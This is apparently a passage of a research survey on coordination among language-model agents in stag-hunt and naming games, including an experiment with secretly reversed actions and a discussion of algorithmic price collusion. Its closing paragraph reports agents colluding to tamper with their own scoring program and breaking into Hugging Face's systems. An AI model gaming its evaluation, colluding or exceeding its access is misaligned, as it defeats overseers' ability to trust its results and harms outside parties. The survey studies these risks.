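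Links mattered so little in the stag hunt partly because they added almost nothing to the standard report. If all ten agents have to hunt, an agent only needs to know how many chose hare, and every agent already knew that. There was also little room for improvement. The model coordinated so easily under weaker rules that the researchers required all ten to hunt, and the prompt told agents that everyone earns "far more" by coordinating on stag. Information could therefore still matter in stag hunts where agents know less or begin with more doubt.

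The timing of information may matter in such cases. In an exploratory comparison with 25 links, groups that received most of their information late averaged 1,247, while groups that received it at a steady rate averaged 1,857. With only 12 groups in each setting, this difference could be due to chance. The groups informed late earned less than they would have by always hunting hare, so some of their agents must have kept hunting stag without success.

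### When the public record is false

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied stag hunts in which agents could not rely on what they saw. In the main setting, five copies of a model chose in turn, and each could read the choices and short explanations of those before it. Stag yielded a payoff of 4 if at least three agents chose it and 0 otherwise, and hare always yielded 2. The researchers repeated this with seven models, for up to four rounds.

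They selected some agents at random and secretly reversed their actions.

1. The agent chooses stag or hare, and the simulator records this original choice.
2. The simulator replaces the choice with its opposite.
3. The same model writes an explanation that fits the new action.
4. Later agents see only the replacement, which also determines whether the hunt succeeds.

This produces two measures of success. One counts the agents' original choices, and the other counts the public actions after the reversals.

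| Agents with reversed actions | Success by original choices | Success by public actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

Much of the fall in the second measure comes directly from the simulator reversing agents' choices, so that measure alone can't show that cooperation collapsed. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses three of those choices, only two public stag choices remain and the hunt fails, even if no agent has lost any confidence in the others.

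Liu and colleagues therefore do not call the fall a behavioural tipping point. That would require a sudden change in what the agents themselves chose, and their original choices declined much more gradually.

The original choices still don't show what would have happened without interference, because agents had already responded to false reports from others. The five-agent setting also had no matching groups without reversals. Each reversal changed both the report and the action that counted, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of false information.

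Agents responded to the reports they saw. An agent that saw only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that saw only hare reports. A rule that chooses stag whenever the share of stag reports so far is above the payoff threshold matched 83% of choices, but only 62% of those made by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

These agents had good reason to start with stag. An agent that chooses stag needs only two of its four partners to join it. If each partner chooses stag with probability one half, that happens 11 times in 16, so stag averages 2.75 and hare 2. Stag has the higher average whenever that probability is above about 0.39, which makes it the risk-dominant choice, although Liu and colleagues describe hare that way. The prompt also told agents to help the group reach the "best equilibrium". The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to doubt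 in a game that favours stag, and stag choices might decline faster in one that favours hare.

The agents may also have trusted one another for too long. The others averaged 1.70 a round when the simulator reversed 60% of agents, and 1.44 when it reversed 80%. They could have earned 2 a round by always hunting hare.

### How far the theory carries over

The theory predicts that a group's starting point can determine its convention, and the naming game supports this. With most models, groups kept whichever name they started with, even if they would rarely have chosen it from an empty history. Llama 3.1 was an exception, because only one of its two conventions was stable. Neither of these stag hunt experiments compared groups that started with a history of hunting stag with otherwise identical groups that started with a history of hunting hare.

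Two studies also support the prediction that doubt about others makes agents switch to hare. Liu and colleagues found that agents chose stag less often when they saw fewer others report it. In the four-player hunt of El Mir and colleagues, telling agents about missing messages greatly reduced stag hunting. But nobody has measured whether language models switch near the calculated p* when only the payoffs change.

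The evidence doesn't yet show whether larger groups find a joint hunt harder. Naming-game groups of 24 and 200 agents agree at similar speeds, but each interaction involves only two agents. In the ten-agent hunt, groups often hunted stag even though the selfish threshold is 0.94. This shows that a strong starting tendency to hunt stag can meet a high threshold, but group size may still matter. A direct test would vary only how many agents must hunt and keep the model, prompt and payoffs the same.

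The long-run predictions from mistake counting are also untested in stag hunts between language models. Twenty rounds are far too few to observe a change of convention that can take thousands of revisions. Results from the naming game suggest that a test would need to measure mistakes separately under each convention.

Gradient learners adjust their policies in small steps, whereas a prompt-driven language model can reverse its choice after one mismatch, as Llama 3.1 did in the naming game, or keep choosing stag while it loses points. Its response depends on its earlier training and on how the prompt presents the history, so the payoffs alone are not enough to predict it.

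This also makes a prompt-driven convention easier to reset. Deleting the agents' histories returns them to the model's starting tendency, whereas a trained policy keeps what it has learned in its weights. Resetting helps only if that tendency leads to a better convention than the one the agents had.

### Shared models and people outside the group

When all the agents in a group use the same model, they have similar starting points, which can help them coordinate on either equilibrium. An update to the model or the shared prompt can move the whole group from one side of p* to the other. Developers should therefore test groups as well as single agents, and start some of the test groups with a history of playing hare.

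Even a successful stag convention may be harmful, because payoff dominance counts only the players' payoffs. Suppose two sellers repeatedly choose between keeping prices high and undercutting each other. The total payoffs, taken from Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, are 7.5 each if both keep prices high and 5 each if both undercut. High prices are the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but customers pay more. Anything that makes the sellers more likely to cooperate, such as prosociality towards each other, also makes high prices more likely.

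Martucci and colleagues review simulations in which independent Q-learners reached high prices in this way without explicit agreement. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in real markets. Critics of one influential simulation argue that its learners took implausibly long to reach high prices, and that the field lacks a clear definition of collusion between algorithms. Language models start with knowledge of pricing and cooperation that these Q-learners lacked, so the results may not carry over to language models.

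Outside such games, agents have already coordinated in ways that harmed others. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the program that scored their work, and in the process broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
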